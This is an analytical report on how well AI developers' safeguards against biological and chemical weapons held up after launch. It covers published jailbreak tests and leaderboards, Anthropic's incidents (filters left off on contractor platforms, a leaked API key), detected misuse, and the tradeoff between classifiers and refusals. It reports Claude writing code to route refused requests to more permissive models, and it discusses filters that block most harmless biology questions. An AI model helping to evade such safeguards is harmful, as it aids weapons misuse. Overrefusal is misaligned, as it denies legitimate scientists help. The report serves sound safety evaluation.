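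## Independent tests after launch

Once a company releases a hosted model, anyone with an account can attack it and publish the results without the developer's approval, which hired testers often need. But outside testers usually can't see which safeguard layer failed to block a request, and often nobody else checks how they grade the model's answers.

### The six-hour test of Claude Opus 4

Within days of the release of Claude Opus 4, FAR.AI announced on social media that it had found a universal jailbreak and obtained instructions for making a chemical weapon in a six-hour test. Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, had announced a similar success on the day of the release.

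An Anthropic employee replied that both attacks were out of scope because they concerned chemical weapons and the new classifiers covered only biological ones. FAR.AI had missed the footnote stating this limit. It accepted the correction and said it had not meant to mislead anyone.

The test still exposed a gap, since FAR.AI took less than a working day to get past the older protections that Anthropic relied on for chemical weapons. FAR.AI's professional testers read Anthropic's announcement and mistakenly thought that the classifiers covered chemistry, so many other readers probably did too.

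The test doesn't show whether the biological filters work, because the attack never had to get past a classifier trained on its subject. FAR.AI later tested biology too and found a general method that bypassed those filters. It estimated that the work took about 40 person-hours, and Anthropic patched the weakness after FAR.AI reported it. In its 2025 newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI listed "critical vulnerabilities" in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. It had tested GPT-5 under contract for OpenAI.

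The difference between six hours and 40 suggests that the classifiers made an expert's work several times harder. The comparison is rough, because FAR.AI already knew the model when it started on biology. But 40 hours is close to the average of 50 that the winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed.

### NBC News and OpenAI's smaller models

In October 2025, journalists tried a single, simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models and got hundreds of answers about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) gives these results:

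| Model | How often the jailbreak worked | OpenAI's stricter protections |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250 times (97.2%) | None on downloaded copies |
| o4-mini | 93% | Not labeled High |
| gpt-5-mini | 49% | Depends on the version |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 times | Yes, when the reasoning model answers |

The result for gpt-5-mini seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its monitors covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. This is hard to judge, partly because "gpt-5-mini" could mean either of two models. The "mini" that OpenAI offers outside developers is gpt-5-thinking-mini, the small version of the reasoning model, which the monitors covered. ChatGPT also had gpt-5-main-mini, a small version of the fast model, which OpenAI did not list as covered. NBC News described gpt-5-mini as the model ChatGPT falls back on after a free user sends ten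 messages in five hours, but did not specify which version it tested.

If the fast model answered NBC News's questions, the result doesn't contradict OpenAI, but it would mean that anyone could reach a less protected model by using up a small allowance. If the reasoning model answered, the monitors should have checked its answers, but only those about biology. NBC News asked about many kinds of harm and published no separate figure for biological questions, so the 49% doesn't show whether the monitors failed.

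Twenty refusals are also too few to show that GPT-5 was safe from this jailbreak. Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all declined to answer NBC News' questions about weapons, but the test used only one jailbreak prompt, and a real attacker would try others.

NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and would probably not have worked together. The review is useful evidence about the quality of jailbroken answers, but people can download gpt-oss-120b and run it without any of OpenAI's filters.

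### How to weigh a jailbreak announcement

Many claims about new models come with much less detail. In February 2026, AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, said it had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes. According to CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, the model gave detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus.

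Sarin is a chemical weapon, so that part of the claim has the same problem as FAR.AI's first test unless Anthropic had expanded the classifiers to cover chemistry. Smallpox is a biological threat, so if Claude Opus 4.6 gave usable instructions for making it, AIM Intelligence had got past the protections that Anthropic considered most important.

The announcement gives little reason to be confident of that. It mentions no biologist or chemist who checked the answers, and it describes them both as "detailed instructions" and as "procedural framing", which could mean much less. A model can write a convincing recipe that fails, and a security researcher may not notice. AIM Intelligence also published no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the method worked repeatedly or only produced a few striking answers. It blamed a change that made the model refuse less often, but that would not explain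 how a dangerous answer got past a separate classifier.

AIM Intelligence sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results, and its announcement alone is weak evidence that the biological filters failed. The claim could still be true, and Anthropic would have had good reason to investigate it.

Other vendors publish success rates, which are more useful only if readers know what counts as a success. In August 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Cisco had bypassed the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. The article describes the result as information about biological weapons, which could include anything from the history of a weapons program to a laboratory procedure.

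Automated grading can also inflate jailbreak success rates. Some older tests counted a jailbreak as successful if the model began by agreeing to help. This method no longer works well because OpenAI's safe completions can begin that way and still be harmless, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, therefore had three other models recheck every apparent success against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and counted only those that a majority confirmed.

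Tests of the same model can give very different results. Birur, Baswa and colleagues (2025), at the security company Enkrypt AI, tested ten commercial models with prompts about CBRN weapons. Claude Opus 4 did best, with attacks succeeding 2% of the time, compared with 96% for a small model from the French company Mistral. Yet FAR.AI had jailbroken Claude Opus 4 on chemical weapons in six hours, because a human attacker can keep changing the attack until it works.

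The public record is also incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers outside the companies' bounty programs have no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak. Secrecy agreements can stop researchers in the programs from disclosing weaknesses, even after they are fixed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Some of the most serious findings may therefore never become public, while a company seeking publicity can announce a minor finding immediately.

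### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

FAR.AI published a more systematic test in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks on the leading hosted models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

The team started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five kinds of threat. The team first tried each attack on eight requests of each kind and dropped it for any kind on which it succeeded less than half the time. Where an attack passed this test, the team tried it on 24 more requests of the same kind and, if it passed again, on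 all 72.

According to its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests about one kind of threat.

No attack met that test against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one existed. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini.

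These headline costs hide the most important result for biological weapons. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for each kind of threat, allowing for near-identical jailbreaks and the expense of confirming that an attack works reliably:

| Threat | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
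| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. On Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak that was universal for at least one kind of threat, but not for biology. FAR.AI's launch post obscured this by stating that the $58 attack extracted harmful information in "every domain we tested".

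Gleave attributed the difference partly to companies having started with biology, since good safeguards take about a year to develop. Gleave also said the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

The companies' filters also prioritized biology. When the team sent its technical requests without any jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of the biological ones before the model answered. Claude Fable 5 blocked 100% of the chemical requests, Grok 4.5 blocked 38.9%, and the other two each blocked only 2.8%. By then, Anthropic's filters therefore also covered chemical weapons, the kind FAR.AI had asked about in its first test of Claude Opus 4.

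### What the comparison left out

FAR.AI called its test a minimum standard and warned that passing it does not make a model secure. Most importantly, the test omits adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt after each failure. These attacks require more resources but work better against the strongest defenses. Gleave thought a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had passed the test, to help with cyberattacks.

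The $14,000 figure is an estimate, and nobody spent that much and then succeeded. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, and $14,000 is the estimated cost of searching for a successful attack at that rate. The figure depends on the size of the test and is the same for every model the team failed to break, so it can't show which of those models is strongest. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

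The tests may also have missed some universal jailbreaks for biology. Three automated graders judged the answers, and when the team compared them with human judgments, they had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses were probably spread less evenly across attacks, because the team still found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the graders missed 27% of successes.

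Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate. They cited recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models' answers much worse. If this also held for attacks that get past the classifiers, it would weaken one of Anthropic's 2025 arguments.

FAR.AI had worked with both companies whose models passed, and it had developed some of the test's attack techniques itself. Those companies may therefore already have fixed weaknesses that the test looked for. Such fixes would really improve security, but they could make the companies' lead look larger than it is. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index, which makes it less likely that FAR.AI's connections explain the ranking.

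The attacks contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have passed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

A model with no known universal jailbreak can still give individual dangerous answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that one attempt has a 2.9% chance of breaking the biological safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries.

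### Why the 2026 results don't apply to the 2025 models

FAR.AI did not include Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 in the comparison. The oldest models it tested from Anthropic and OpenAI were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also had no universal jailbreaks. By then, both companies had spent more than a year repairing and redesigning their safeguards, and Anthropic had developed a new generation of its classifiers. Timm and colleagues wrote that the 2026 protections were much more robust than the earlier ones.

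A good result in July 2026 can't show how strong the original protections were, because nobody ran the same attacks on them in 2025. FAR.AI's 40 hours of work on Claude Opus 4's biological filters is more direct evidence, although it describes one team's success rather than an average.

Even results for a current model can go out of date quickly, because a company can change a hosted model's protections without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. The nonprofit now reruns its 542 prompts regularly. Most models' scores stayed fairly steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model suddenly began answering many more of the harmless prompts.

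## What monitoring and incident reports showed in use

In 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular reports on how its protections worked with real users. They include information that testing could not provide, such as Anthropic's admission that the biological filters had been off for some users for eleven months. OpenAI has published much less about what happened after its launches, so most of the public evidence on how the safeguards worked in use is about Claude.

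### Jailbreaks after the release of Claude Opus 4

Before the release, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compares this forecast with the first nine months of use.

In that time, Anthropic had not learned of any public universal jailbreak. The firms it had hired to search private forums and black markets had not found one either. Anthropic did learn of jailbreaks through its bounty program and outside red-teamers, and it had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on. Most seemed to make the model's answers worse, although Anthropic had done only limited testing of this.

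Anthropic's forecast would have allowed for 27 to 54 days with a public jailbreak over nine months, but the company knew of none.

Anthropic wrote that the privately discovered jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though it had expected many repairs to take between one and ten days. It did not publish the number of jailbreaks or how long each one kept working, but promised to return to the subject in its next report.

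If each public jailbreak took 30 days to fix, three in a year would prove the forecast wrong. The forecast has held so far because public jailbreaks were rare, not because Anthropic fixed them quickly.

Anthropic also counts only jailbreaks that people can easily find by searching the internet, so its count of zero excludes FAR.AI's method for bypassing the biological filters of Claude Opus 4 and the universal jailbreaks that British and American government testers reported privately. The count is good evidence that a novice could not simply look up a working jailbreak, but weaker evidence about people who discover one themselves or buy one. Anthropic acknowledged that the firms it hired might have found no jailbreaks for sale because they never got into the places where people sell them.

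Anthropic had also planned to scan its own traffic afterward with offline monitors to find secret jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had "de-emphasized" this layer because the results had not been actionable enough to make it a priority. Offline monitoring was one of the few ways to notice a jailbreak that its inventor had not disclosed, so the company now depends more heavily on outsiders to report what they find.

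An average of more than 100 outsiders a month had taken part in the bounty program since May 2025, and Anthropic had raised the maximum reward to $45,000. The absence of public jailbreaks is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards worked than it would be if few people had tried to break them.

But the bounty did not find everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, and noticed that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what a capable attacker could find. Anthropic's later results support his doubt, since an automated system it built that year did better than nearly all of the best bounty entries.

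### Eleven months without filters

The August report also revealed that tens of thousands of people had used Anthropic's protected models without the biological filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters had not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

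About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. They had around 133 million exchanges with the models, an average of roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority could ask whatever they wanted rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic left the vetting of these people to the outside firms that supplied them. It later admitted that many of those firms could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for people who might use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons. It added in a footnote that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the firms, for instance as a red-teamer.

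Anthropic deliberately turns the filters off for some customers. As of February, it had allowed up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, all after manual vetting, and it offered unfiltered models to US government users with security clearances. Nobody had decided to give the contractors this access, and they outnumbered the exempted commercial users by nearly five to one.

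The cause was a software flag intended only for Anthropic's internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's systems neither recorded suspicious exchanges nor passed them on for review. The only way to find them was to go back to the raw transcripts.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

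| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

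The check is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that had no obvious explanation, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so a malicious contractor would not have stood out, and Anthropic had identified red-teaming as a way for malicious people to gain access. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have settled the question with modest effort.

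The search could also have missed something, since a language model selected the transcripts that people saw. A contractor who spread harmless-looking questions over many conversations would have been particularly hard to spot.

The short length of the conversations is also only limited reassurance. It is reassuring if an attacker needs weeks of continuous advice, as Anthropic assumes, but Mowshowitz thought one exchange could substantially help someone stuck on a single step. A contractor could also have had many short conversations over several months.

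Anthropic wrote that the failure pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk of Claude helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". That report had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, and Anthropic now judged that the risk in February had been "low".

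An outside tip in April 2026 exposed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken the model's weights or seen customers' data.

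Mowshowitz thought the contractors were unlikely to have used the key for biological weapons. He was more worried that someone might have trained a rival system on the model's answers. The quick response is encouraging, but it began only after someone outside the company raised the issue.

### A filter that is beaten and a filter that is off

The contractors did not need a jailbreak, which makes this failure very different from the ones that red-teamers and bounty hunters look for.

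| | The filter is beaten | The filter is off |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A working jailbreak | An account on the affected route |
| Quality of the answers | Often worse | As good as the model can give |
| Warning signs | Failed attempts that the filter blocks | None from the filter |
| How the company finds out | Bounties, red-teaming and monitoring | Checking that the filter runs everywhere |
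| Repair | Train the filter on the attack | Turn the filter on |

The filters on the feedback platforms had already been off for nine months when Anthropic repeated, in February 2026, that it expected periods with the output filters down to be rare. It also repeated that such a period would be worse than one with a universal jailbreak available.

By that measure, the contractors had something worse than a universal jailbreak every day for eleven months. The comparison with the forecast is not exact, because the forecast is about jailbreaks that anyone can look up, and a member of the public would have had to get hired to have the contractors' access. The models also presumably still refused many requests, though this probably would not have stopped a determined person.

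Better classifiers would have made no difference. A larger bounty would not have helped either, because bounty hunters use special accounts on which the filters are running. All the figures on how many attacks the classifiers block were measured with the filter working. Estimating how well users' traffic was protected also requires knowing what share of it went through the filter, which Anthropic has not published.

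The failure also shows why counting layers can be misleading. On these platforms, a single flag controlled both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of suspicious exchanges, which are supposed to back each other up.

Anthropic already had a simple check for this kind of gap. It regularly sent identical test prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that the filters blocked the same content on each. A similar test on the feedback platforms should have revealed the problem on the first day, but Anthropic didn't run one there because it had not thought of its contractors as potential attackers.

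Mowshowitz was less troubled by the mistake than by how long it lasted and how many people it affected. He wrote that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would now think it quite likely that they had literally gone around them, without needing a jailbreak. He still accepted Anthropic's rating of the biological risk as low, and he praised the company for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet.

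The Next Web considered the gap the most serious part of the August report, although most of the press had led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk that its models might cause harm on their own. It also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review. An outside reviewer could have read more of the flagged transcripts and looked for similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic said it had published the failure partly so that other developers would check their own systems, but The Next Web reported that no rival had released anything comparable.

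### The misuse that Anthropic detected

The following month, Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes them as illustrations chosen from a larger range of worrying activity. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, or customers of resellers who got around those restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant to cause harm.

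| Research | What the filters did |
|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the requests |
| Planning for experiments on bird flu in mammals | Blocked this work on the stronger models, so the user turned to weaker ones |
| A grant application on viruses related to smallpox | Allowed it |
| A collection of venom molecules, with software to design new ones | Mostly allowed it |
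| The redesign of several toxins for a national program | Mostly allowed it |

The first case is the clearest success. In May 2026, the classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but Anthropic was concerned because a military institute would carry it out. Its investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

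Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind the platform and informed the authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further under new identities. At that point, the platform's customers could still reach Claude through companies whose agreements barred Anthropic from keeping their data. The platform also began using more permissive models from other developers for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

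This is the best public evidence so far on how well bans work, and it supports those who doubted them. A ban delayed this operator by only a few days. It might delay a lone novice much longer, since a novice would not have a reseller's supply of accounts, but a novice could also become one of the reseller's customers. The filters worked better than the bans because they kept blocking the dangerous requests, which led the operator to start sending them to other models. Filters can therefore prevent misuse of Claude, but the public is still at risk unless the other models refuse these requests too.

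The bird flu case tests Anthropic's decision to give its models different levels of protection. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. All were with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which had only ASL-2 protections. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with analyzing data, planning studies and editing, and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

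If that judgment is right, the division worked as intended. But Anthropic was assessing its own decision, and the exchanges continued for weeks before it acted on them. The case also fits the assumption that people working on a long biological project will return to the model repeatedly, giving the developer many chances to notice them.

The smallpox-related case is harder to reconcile with that assumption. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, to write a grant application in a single session of about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A grant application is far from a weapon, but it is a substantial piece of work, and the user had a laboratory and the necessary training.

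In the two cases that involved venoms and toxins, Anthropic wrote that the work went ahead largely unimpeded "by design". It had built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm, and these users were professionals studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, which would not have applied if the scientists had lived in a country where Claude is available. One of them had told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports, which is suspicious but could also be ordinary secrecy about unfinished work.

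Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, because a request's text often does not reveal the user's intent. It argued that developers also need to know who their users are and keep enough data to investigate them. The last case supports this, since the evidence that worried Anthropic came from the user's institution and reports, not from any single question.

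The five cases provide little evidence about the people ASL-3 was meant to stop, because none involved a novice trying to make a weapon. That could mean that few novices tried, that they gave up after a refusal, or that Anthropic did not notice them. The company also chose the cases because they were unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is. The closest figure to a rate comes from a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

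Press coverage made the filters look more effective than they were. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, led with Anthropic's efforts to block misuse and described only the chikungunya request in detail. It reported that Anthropic had blocked every malicious activity the company identified, but in four of the five biological cases, Anthropic closed the users' accounts only after Claude had helped them.

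The story also quoted Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningful help with dangerous research. That statement is about sophisticated users. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections because of the risk from novices, and in February 2026 it wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Claude Opus 4 posed when novices used it.

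John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were having to make value judgments for society without democratic oversight. In the toxin cases, for example, Anthropic alone decided that its classifiers should let such work through, and later decided that the people doing it were a cause for concern.

### OpenAI's enforcement drill

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran a two-day drill to test its system for banning users. It sent the red-teaming traffic through the same automated and human checks it planned to use on customers, and by the end it had banned all the active red-teamers.

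The drill showed that the automated checks passed cases to people, and that those people were willing and able to close accounts. This is worth testing because, in the August failure at Anthropic, the filters were not connected to the reviewers and nobody knew.

But these were the easiest accounts to catch. OpenAI did not publish how many there were, or how long it took from the first suspicious message to the ban. Speed matters because OpenAI had promised to respond before misuse could lead to severe harm. The company also did not describe mixing in ordinary biologists to test whether reviewers would wrongly ban them, or letting banned red-teamers try to return with new accounts. Anthropic's experience with the reseller suggests that returning may be the easiest part for an organized group.

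A more demanding drill would have a few testers spread their requests over several weeks, hidden among normal traffic, without telling the reviewers. OpenAI could then measure how many testers it caught and how much help they got before it caught them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments both depend on these two numbers, which neither company has published.

The system card came out on the day of the launch, so it could not include data on bans of real users. There are no public figures on how often OpenAI has banned people, or reported them to the police, for trying to make a biological weapon with ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

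### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Anthropic's reports describe no biological attack carried out with Claude's help. Such attacks are very rare, so this would probably be true even if the safeguards were poor.

Anthropic's August report included rough estimates of a related risk, that a well-resourced group will create and use a new kind of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, the highest estimate was about a 1 in 50 chance per decade, or 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such attack in the 18 months after Claude Opus 4's release is 99.7%. If AI had made the risk ten times greater, the chance would still be about 97%. So 18 months without an attack is very weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk tenfold.

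Mowshowitz, who thought the estimate was too low, made a similar point about motives. He argued that few people want to carry out such an attack, and that most people who want to do something difficult never get around to it. He therefore expected that no one would carry out an attack until long after AI had made it possible for some of the people who might want to. The companies also assume that an attacker needs weeks or months to make a weapon, which would add to the delay.

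Failed attempts could provide an earlier warning, but only if the company notices them. Suppose four people seriously tried to misuse a model. If the company had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all four only about 6% of the time, so finding nobody would be fairly strong evidence that there had been fewer attempts. If it had a 5% chance of catching each one, it would miss all four 81% of the time, and finding nobody would be very weak evidence. On the feedback platforms, the filters had no chance of catching anyone, so eleven months without an alert gave no evidence about misuse there, and Anthropic had none until it went back and read the transcripts.

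The lack of reported incidents is evidence against the most alarming possibility, that many people want to make biological weapons and are held back mainly by not having advice. Many models with weaker protections were available at the time, including some that anyone could download. If a chatbot's advice had been enough, some of those people would probably have succeeded, or at least been caught trying. This is a reason to think the danger was limited in 2025 and 2026, but it is not much evidence about the filters on Claude or ChatGPT, because people who wanted to avoid them could have used another model.

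## The cost to biologists and other legitimate users

Most people who ask Claude or ChatGPT about biology have ordinary reasons, such as an exam, a medical worry or laboratory work. The safeguards against biological weapons affect them too, because no filter can perfectly separate their questions from dangerous ones.

A classifier scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier blocks more of the dangerous exchanges but also more of the harmless ones. Better training can reduce both missed dangerous exchanges and wrongly blocked harmless ones, but with any given classifier the developer has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

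### Why most blocked users are innocent

Even an accurate filter mostly blocks innocent people if dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose a company receives a million requests and ten of them are dangerous. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented example | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 (0.05%) | 4,000 (0.4%) |
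| Share of blocked requests that are dangerous | 1.6% | 0.2% |

With the higher threshold, the filter allows 99.95% of harmless requests, but more than 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Lowering the threshold stops one more dangerous request and blocks 3,500 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if the dangerous request might lead to thousands of deaths, but not if it asks for something found in any textbook.

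The example also shows why a company can't ban everyone its filter blocks. To identify the few dangerous users, it needs human reviewers or evidence of repeated attempts.

About 65% of what OpenAI's monitor flagged in testing was dangerous. That share would probably be much lower among real users, because the test prompts contained far more dangerous material than ordinary traffic does.

### Fewer refusals and less computing

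Classifiers also cost money to run, since they are language models themselves. Anthropic's 2025 version added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of requests from real users. Because dangerous requests are so rare, nearly all of the refused requests were probably harmless.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a two-stage design that needs less computation. The first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

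The probe can be very sensitive because it does not refuse anything itself. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone. They also score each answer together with the question, whereas Anthropic's earlier output classifier received only the answer.

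In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, running it alongside the live product. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions:

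| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The new design explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% that the paper emphasizes. A recent system built on the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so switching designs cut refusals by about a third. The rest of the improvement presumably came from other changes, such as better training or a different threshold.

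The final system also refuses about 40% more traffic than the two-stage version without a probe, but it needs only about an eighth of the computing. The paper reports a 40-fold saving for the final system relative to the single classifier, which uses the most computing of the four designs. Compared with the older design, the saving is about 29-fold. If the older design added 23% to the cost of running Claude, the final system would add less than 1%.

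It is less certain that the final system is also harder to break. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

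The bounty on the two-stage version without a probe, which protected Claude Opus 4, had also produced no fully universal jailbreak. But experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Similar testing might also have found universal jailbreaks for the final system.

The paper also has new evidence on how much jailbreaks weaken Claude Opus 4. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 74.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly. With two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers, it scored 49% and 32.3%. This supports Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks make answers worse, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

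Biologists could experience a much higher refusal rate than the overall 0.05%, because the refusals are bound to be concentrated in the subjects that the classifiers screen. If we assume that 1% of all traffic is about biology and that all the refusals fall on it, the filter would block one biology request in 20. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

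### The wide margin around Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. But when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions.

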